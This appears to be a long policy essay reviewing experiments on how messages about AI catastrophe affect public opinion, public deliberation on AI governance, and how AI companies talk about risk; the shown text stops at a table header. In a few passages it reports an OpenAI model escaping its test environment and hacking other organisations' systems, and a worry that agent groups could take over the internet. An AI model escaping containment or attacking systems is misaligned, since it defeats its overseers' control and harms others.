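Reading about catastrophe for less than an hour can change what people say about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans recruited online to read one of five packets of articles and questioned them before and after. Ninety-seven people read the "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks, which included a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

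The evidence for the first change is overwhelming, since the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not. This ratio doesn't measure how far views moved. The result on safety testing is less certain. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after to avoid repetition, so the second set may simply have invited gloomier answers. They also asked different questions before and after about humans losing control of AI, the belief that such a warning most directly targets, and that result was inconclusive.

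If the fall in confidence is real, it is awkward for campaigners. Safety testing is one of the remedies they want, and people who doubt that testing works have less reason to demand it.

Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, and about half of them read versions that used human terms such as "think". These terms made little or no difference to readers' views. Whether a speaker says that a model "thinks" probably matters less than the rest of the speech.

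*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

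That jump in the median overstates the change. People chose from bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could move only by a whole band. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people stayed in the same band. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

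The audience was unlikely to be typical of the public, since few people would spend an evening at an event with that title. Their median answer before the talk was already 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group. People answered the second survey just after hearing the speaker, who co-wrote the study, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

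A pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach* relied even more on self-reports. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risk, 79 per cent of participants said they had become more concerned. But people are not good at judging how much a message has changed them, and they can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

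Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about the harms AI already does. Their three online experiments, with 10,800 people, compared these headlines with others about AI's present harms or its benefits. The result is evidence against a objection that critics of extinction warnings often raise, that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

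The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* found that present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, still worried participants in the United States and Britain much more than apocalyptic scenarios did. This is the best-designed test of warnings about AI so far, because it was large, randomized and preregistered. Its weakness is that a headline takes seconds to read, and a year of such headlines might have different effects.

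The experiments also can't show what happens in institutions. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but a parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss extinction can't use it to discuss hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and regulators' investigations, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to do.

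### Fear, hope and a single victim

Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, compared three tones of writing about AI risk in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read no article on AI risk. The others read one of three articles, all of which explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

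The fearful article raised readers' estimates of the risk, and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development, more than the other articles did. Nine per cent of its readers gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest possible rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could have been due to chance, so summaries that credit hope with winning more support for regulation overstate the result.

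Readers of the hopeful article did think regulation was more likely to work, and those who thought so were more inclined to support it. This fits the evidence on efficacy from health campaigns. They also found their article more credible than readers of the fearful one found theirs. But Johanna used only one article for each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the differences are probably flukes.

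Stories are another way to arouse feeling. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. Every story raised concern. According to the write-up, the stories about one victim raised it more because readers found them more vivid.

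However, it reports the overall effect of having a victim as −0.06, which would normally mean that stories with a victim raised less concern than statistical ones. The minus sign may only reflect how the researchers coded the two versions. If they gave the statistical stories the higher number, a negative result would mean that the stories with a victim raised more concern. The paper's written claim is probably right, since the advice in its title depends on it, but an effect of that size looks small in either direction. Most of the stories also concerned harms that have already happened to someone. Human extinction has no identifiable victim yet, so a writer has to invent one, as the team did for its story about a nerve agent.

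### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

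This method shows only how messages rank against each other, so someone moved by all 18 could make the same choices as someone moved by none. The team had no control group and did not check whether anyone acted on the messages. Three messages are also few for judging a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. A weapon built with AI's help could also kill huge numbers of people, so the test does not show that every message about catastrophic AI risk fails. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist with a virus than a machine taking over.

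Trippenbach and colleagues say they want to mobilise the public, and most of their paper argues for the approach their test favoured. They also report evidence against their strongest theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. The results come from *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur. On willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the strongest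 harm, not percentages of people willing to act.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but to judge the messages we would need to know how many signed after reading about each harm and how many would have signed without reading anything. The Lab is also not neutral, since its funding request, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. But many of those campaigners talk about extinction, so the Lab had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to rank last.

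The American and British tests found different themes strongest, partly because they did not test the same ones. Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme, and the Lab did not test harm to children separately. Both tests ranked extinction low despite using different methods in different countries, which makes that result more believable than if it came from one test alone. Messages about power may appeal across party lines. In a test of five policy messages reported in *UK Compass*, only a promise to curb "billionaire tech power" appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters.

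People may also be poor judges of which messages will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial of advertisements for local climate events that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. The messages that moved people differed from those that people had said would move them.

### Warnings from chief executives, and a real incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups to find out what makes a catastrophe believable. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

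Between the rounds, more details emerged about how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives in its message with this story. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks plausible. Engagious had expected to need to open with present problems, but had not realised it would also need an example of real harm.

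The rounds can only be compared loosely. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which was better received. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm also played participants an opposing, optimistic script, but describes that script's arguments as weak, so the safety message was not tested against strong counterarguments.

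Perhaps the most useful result, from the first round, was that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch". Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to specific measures. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently.

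A larger poll also suggests that support for AI oversight does not depend on one argument. *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that between 59 and 78 per cent supported oversight, depending on how the question framed it. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models.

### Concern is easier to measure than action

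| Test | What it measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about catastrophe and present harms | People who saw other headlines |
| Hou and colleagues | Views on AI's impact, control and safety testing | The same people before reading |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk, confidence and priority | The same people before the event |
| Johanna | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions and the article's credibility | A control group |
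| Ward's stories | Concern | The same people before reading, and another version |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people found compelling | Other messages |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act, and a petition | Other harms |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script, and policy support | An earlier script |

Nearly all of these tests measured what people think or say. Fewer measured policy support, and the British petition is the only action in the table. The message that changes opinions most may not be the one that changes behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had people discuss political issues with AI models and then offered them real petitions to sign. It found no correlation between how far a conversation changed people's attitudes and how far it changed what they did. AI models did the persuading in that study, and AI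 risk was not the main subject, but the result gives reason to doubt that raising concern leads to action.

Trust in the speaker is almost as neglected. Johanna asked whether the article was credible, and the Engagious groups reacted to named executives. Neither tested whether a frightening warning makes people less willing to believe the same speaker next time. Campaigners need to know this, as do companies and governments that have to issue many warnings.

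The effects may also fade. Hou, Kestin and Johanna took their final measurements soon after people had read or heard the message. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has surveyed public awareness since December 2022 by asking people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. If more people name AI, awareness has grown, but researchers can't use these surveys to work out which message was responsible or whether its effect lasted. Fishkin's team questioned participants in its climate poll again a year later, and researchers testing messages about AI could do the same.

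### Should campaigners lead with nearby harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with harms that people already recognise. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Any parent can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot. If such harms made AI an election issue, politicians would have more reason to regulate it.

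People's reluctance to think about death probably explains less than this suggests. Health warnings are often about dying, and on average they work. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, also stirred the public. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That implies people can face the prospect of mass death once they have an example, as Engagious also found. A real AI incident may therefore work as well as a story about jobs.

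The entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the more political argument that lobbyists do best when few people are paying attention, so an issue has to become prominent before public opinion can beat them. The post's main precedent is the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. The campaign began with what Instagram had shown her, but the resulting Online Safety Act went much further and now covers AI chatbots. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, one that requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Incident reports and independent tests can help address both chatbot harms and catastrophic risks.

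Passing two laws in one session doesn't show that the first helped the second pass. The entrepreneur admits it's unproven that concern about a nearby harm leads to rules for the most capable models, and this is the strategy's weakest point. Anger about a data centre may produce limits on water use, and worry about children may produce age checks, but a company could obey both and still build a model that it can't control. Politicians might even conclude that they had dealt with AI and become complacent.

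Campaigners can reduce this danger by asking for the right policy from the start. The Engagious participants backed tests and a kill switch without first accepting that a catastrophe was likely. So campaigners may not need to frighten most people about extinction. But support won this way could be weak, because people who don't see the danger of AI have little reason to keep supporting tests when an industry says they will eliminate jobs.

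It is also dishonest for someone who mainly fears extinction to talk only about jobs, because this misleads listeners about the reasons for a policy. Nevadans trusted the nuclear industry even less after its plan to manipulate them leaked. The case for leading with nearby harms is already public, so opponents of regulation can quote it. One person who commented on the forum post refused to join a movement focused only on extinction, because the arguments for it seemed wrong, but would join one about harms that are already visible. That person would be a welcome ally, but would have good reason to feel cheated if the second movement turned out to be secretly focused on extinction.

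Starting with a present problem is not in itself dishonest, since many people worry about both present problems and catastrophe. The Engagious script covered both, in that order, in a single message. Speakers are dishonest when they hide a concern that listeners would want to know about before giving their support.

Extinction may also be the right subject for a smaller audience. According to the forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI talked about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved people who already work on AI safety, though they consider these people unusual. A message that does not move most people can still recruit the few who will spend years on a cause, and a ranking based on average reactions would not show this.

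A better experiment could test both the political objection and the ethical one. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, a message about catastrophe, or one that moves from jobs to catastrophe. A month later, they would offer everyone a real petition calling for independent testing of powerful AI models before release. Before offering it, they would tell half of each group why the campaigners had chosen that group's message. If, among people who had read only about jobs, those told the reason signed less often than those who weren't, leading with nearby harms would have a drawback that existing studies could not detect.

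## What has public deliberation on AI achieved so far?

Most people in the message tests spent a few minutes with an article or a headline. Since 2023, companies, governments and civic groups have also asked members of the public for a more considered view of AI. Companies paid for the largest of these exercises, and mostly asked how a chatbot should talk or what an AI agent may do for its user. None of the main exercises let citizens decide whether a company should build or release a dangerous model.

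### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles. In the 2023 version of this method, a model wrote pairs of answers, an AI judged which answer fitted a principle better, and training rewarded that answer. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked 1,002 US adults to supply the principles (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

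Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Everyone had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own, and in total participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and requests that this kind of training could not carry out, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

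Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. To score a statement, the organisers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller agreed with a statement, it would have the support of more than 80 per cent of all voters but score only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85 per cent support. The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

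*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the scoring let the smaller group block what the larger one wanted. But the scoring protected only the two groups the software found. A minority of 3 per cent spread across both could lose every vote without affecting the scores much.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles, and otherwise trained them the same way. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and maths. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and they left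 the model to resolve conflicts between them. Participants did not hear from experts or discuss the principles with each other, so this was a consultation rather than deliberation. It also covered a chatbot's behaviour and values, not catastrophic risk.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution. The law professor Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the document does not mention the 2023 experiment. Abiri also treats the 50 per cent overlap as 50 per cent divergence, which overstates the disagreement, since everybody might accept a principle that appears in only one list. The complaint about who decides does not depend on that number, because Anthropic had shown that it could train a model on public input and then wrote the next constitution without any comparable process.

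### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In May 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. It gave $100,000 to each of 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The teams built tools such as video discussions and public audits of AI models. Many teams found that opinions could change from day to day and that people without good internet access were hard to reach, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. One team found that 85 per cent of its participants wanted any policy updated regularly as AI changed, Rappler reports.

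OpenAI then set up a small team to apply the ideas. In August 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document, and that the company changed it in some of the places where they disagreed. This is the clearest case of public input changing an AI company's rules, though OpenAI wrote the document that people reacted to and chose which objections to accept. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the 2023 programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do.

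Meta's forums involved far more discussion. Meta paid for deliberative polls run with James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, starting in 2022 with one on bullying in virtual reality. In the next, over 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide chatbots' advice and interactions with people, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). In 2025 Meta held another forum, on AI wearables such as smart glasses. Software ran the small groups there, prompting quiet people to speak and intervening when someone was rude (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

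In November 2025 the format spread to other firms. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a forum backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk chores but cautious about medical and financial tasks. They became more open to such tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI, and preferred an agent to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location. Stanford planned a second forum, with more companies, for 2026.

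These are sensible answers to the questions the sponsors asked. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, those questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether an agent is too dangerous to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the most capable models, were not among the six sponsors.

### Governments and civic groups

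Public bodies and charities could have asked the public about catastrophic AI risk, but they have mostly asked about other things. The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI brought about 40 Americans together online in 2023. "High risk" here is a regulator's term for uses of AI where a mistake can badly harm someone, not for threats to humanity. The assembly was a research exercise, so no authority had to respond to it.

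The UK People's Panel came closest to discussing catastrophic risk, because it met during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which was about the most capable models. The campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow the debates around the summit. The panel's recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens. But the panel was attached to the fringe events, not the summit itself, and ministers had not promised to reply.

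While Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2024, it convened a government-backed panel of 60 people, drawn by lot, to discuss Europe's approach to AI. Its first weekend was in Brussels that February, according to DemocracyNext. EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act two months earlier, so the panel came too late to influence Europe's most important law on AI.

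Several newer exercises with official backing touch on AI only marginally. In autumn 2026, about 65 Brussels residents were due to discuss sustainable digital technology and send recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). An EU citizens' panel that finished in November dealt with democratic resilience (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*). In Canada, earlier assemblies on online expression asked for a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and openness about algorithmic decisions (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*).

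### Letting an AI agent speak for you

AI policy involves more decisions than most people have time to consider, so researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. The 746 American participants each went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic in AI safety, and helped divide a budget among four priorities for that topic. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

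| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a written discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Participants preferred joining the discussion themselves to sending an agent, but the other four speakers in this "direct discussion" were AI agents playing invented people. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, participants split evenly between joining it and sending an agent. They rated direct discussion and the agent process about equally fair, and direct discussion changed their own budgets slightly more, by 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9.

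The paper's main result is that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure matches only one of the satisfaction measures, a questionnaire people answered after each process. The published effect sizes imply 58 per cent (0.33 / 0.57) on the direct comparison in the table and 40 per cent (0.08 / 0.20) on the ratings people gave during the processes.

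A separate experiment used 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if that person had told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. Speaking later in the discussion also helped. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large gave them the least.

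So citizens who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, would have more say than others. If everyone learned how, all the agents would be long-winded and stubborn. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how much each agent can say, but have not tested this. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

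Agents may also agree too readily. In a first round of 1,000 simulated discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, they reached agreement at the earliest point the rules allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the result. The researchers switched the topic to budgets to force some disagreement. Real citizens' assemblies on hard questions do not agree this easily, as the angry session on carbon tax in France showed. In the Canadian essay series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens would say. Anthis and colleagues also want agents to amplify people's input, not replace it, but a government short of time and money may use them as a replacement anyway.

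### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal focuses on catastrophic risk. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay appeared on 23 September 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI progress.

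Landemore and Tang ask why the AI race continues if the people running it want to slow down. They compare it to the "stag hunt", a problem that game theorists took from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go first. In this comparison, the people running the AI race would rather slow down together, but each will race ahead if they expect someone else to.

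As an invented example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. The company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 60 per cent. If it has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so it races. If inspections raised its estimate for each rival to 98 per cent, the chance that all five would slow down would be 90 per cent, and the company would slow down without being forced.

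That is why Landemore and Tang want assurance rather than a world government. They think it requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which could provide the verification. But evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge them against the companies' own thresholds, will not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government, so the citizens' assembly would be the witness.

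The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company or government thinks that racing while everyone else waits would be worth 12, more than the 10 from a shared slowdown, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Better inspections then make matters worse, because it can see when the others have stopped. Some officials seem to think this way. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes one at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". An assembly could still pressure such a government, but it would have to change what the government wants, not just reassure it about China.

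A government might also not believe people drawn by lot, because they could not inspect a data centre and would depend on the same evaluators as everybody else. Organisers would have to draw members in China and the United States without either government choosing them. An assembly is better placed to judge how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, questions that no inspector can answer.

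A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had proposed a faster process that relies on the companies. Chatbots with around a billion users each could ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. The companies' models would draft a set of principles from the answers within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions with each other, and national assemblies and a final global one could amend or replace it. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

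Landemore raises three problems with the first stage: chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, the public could not easily see how models had turned millions of answers into a draft, and models tend to leave out moral differences between cultures. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people and that later generations corrected them, but those corrections took a century or more. Landemore also overstates the evidence in saying that Anthropic's 2023 experiment already proved that this stage can work. The experiment showed that a thousand Americans could agree on how a chatbot should behave, but it did not show that the world could agree on what AI is for.

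### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Other campaigners want to give citizens a role in existing talks. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five ways to do this, including a global assembly and regional panels that would report to international summits. By 2026 this had grown into a campaign for a "citizens' track" in international AI governance, supported by groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India. According to Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign launched its white paper around meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and later sent recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies.

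The campaign for a citizens' track on AI governance has mostly made plans and found partners, and has not yet produced an assembly whose findings a government had to answer. The executive summary of the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that AI governance without public involvement will lack legitimacy and may provoke backlash. British ministers gave much the same reason for public debate in 2004, then confined the debate to impacts. Diplomats who accept the citizens' track only to avoid backlash could similarly ask communities how to use AI but never whether to build it.

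Even DemocracyNext doubts that a global assembly could lead to much action, and prefers local and regional ones. A city can carry out its residents' recommendations about AI in schools or policing, but it can do very little about a model trained on another continent. Local assemblies are therefore much better suited to present harms than to catastrophic ones.

### Speed, secrets and nobody to answer

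Assemblies work slowly compared with AI companies. As one answer to this, the Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies should settle values and acceptable levels of risk in advance and leave emergencies to others. Citizens might decide, for example, that no company may release a model that has evaded its developers' control in tests. Inspectors could then apply that rule to each new model within days.

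Rules written in advance cover only the dangers people can foresee. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise wrote rules for a chatbot that answers questions, and by 2026 AI agents were escaping from test environments. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests permanent panels that could reconvene quickly, with separate juries for safety and for the economy. Members of a permanent panel would already know the basics, though they would gradually become less like the public. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues instead that slowing decisions down may be a benefit. This will persuade people who already want AI to slow down, but not people who fear losing to China.

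Secrecy is a harder problem for catastrophic risk than for wearables. Citizens cannot judge whether a model is safe without the results of its safety tests, and some of those results would help an attacker or a competitor. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could take part in discussions that depend on private information. But the people they represent could not see that information, so they could not tell whether their agents had argued well. A small group of citizens who agreed to confidentiality could question the people who ran the tests, as South Australia's jurors questioned experts on nuclear waste. Everyone else, however, would get the group's conclusions without the evidence.

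Public deliberation also needs someone who can act on its conclusions. South Korea's president could restart two reactors, but no one can set the pace of AI for the whole world. Even within the United States, it is unclear who would respond to the public's conclusions. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House that Austin describes as voluntary and only "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own standards body, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Austin points out that a government agency oversees the stockbrokers' body, but none oversees the new one.

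In an article carried by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas propose adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board's appointed members with one. That would give citizens real power over one company, but its competitors could carry on as before, and might gain if the assembly were cautious.

### When is participation public relations?

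Companies had good reasons to consult people in these years even if they did not plan to use the answers. A forum makes a firm look responsible and able to govern itself. Critics call consulting people for these reasons participation-washing. In the Canadian essay series, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can generate plenty of engagement but no influence unless an institution is committed to acting on the results. Abiri similarly argues that publishing Anthropic's constitution does not make its authors answerable to the people it affects.

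Some of the evidence fits the suspicion that company-sponsored forums are close to advertising, able only to confirm what their sponsors already do. Meta lists what people concluded in the 2025 industry forum but doesn't name any product it changed as a result. In the Stanford announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer said that the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. According to Rappler, one of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who took part became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. This is encouraging only if the public then gets to help guide it, because otherwise the participants were misled.

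The companies and their partners have some good replies. In the industry forum, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing papers for balance, and Stanford published the results, so outsiders can hold the sponsors to them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) described the grants from the start as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. OpenAI did change its Model Spec. Probably no one else would have paid for deliberation on this scale in 2023, when few governments were interested.

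None of these replies addresses who chooses the question. A sponsor can pay for balanced papers and an honest count and still limit the discussion to wearables. Sweden's nuclear companies also paid for scrutiny of their own plans, but the towns could reject them. To show that its forum is more than publicity, an AI company could let an independent committee set the question, say in advance which decision the answer might change, and publish its reasons if it doesn't follow the answer.

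## How should AI companies speak about risks they create?

When an AI company warns of catastrophe while building more powerful models, critics can reply that it either doesn't believe its own warning or believes it and is being reckless. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it," and thought the headline belonged in a satirical newspaper.

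Keeping quiet is no way out either, as the British government found with BSE.

### Amodei's advice and his later proposals

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive set out three rules for talking about AI risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The first is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable or, more broadly, treating AI risk like a religion. He thinks sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made a political backlash inevitable. The second is to acknowledge uncertainty, since AI may progress more slowly than he expects and some of the dangers may never appear. The third is to ask for the lightest regulation that would work, because regulation can backfire and the sceptics it coerces may turn out to be right.

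The second rule has the best support, because the experiments found that giving a range barely reduced trust in a source. His account of the backlash is less well supported. Pew found Americans just as worried about AI in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023, though politicians may well have turned from AI's risks to its opportunities, as he says.

Amodei also wrote in January that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Eight months later he thought he had that evidence, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds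 of billions of dollars of damage.

His main remedy was "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees who check whether a company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. He suggested organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for this role. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November and outlined a law.

| Essay | What it asks of governments | What Anthropic does alone |
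|---|---|---|
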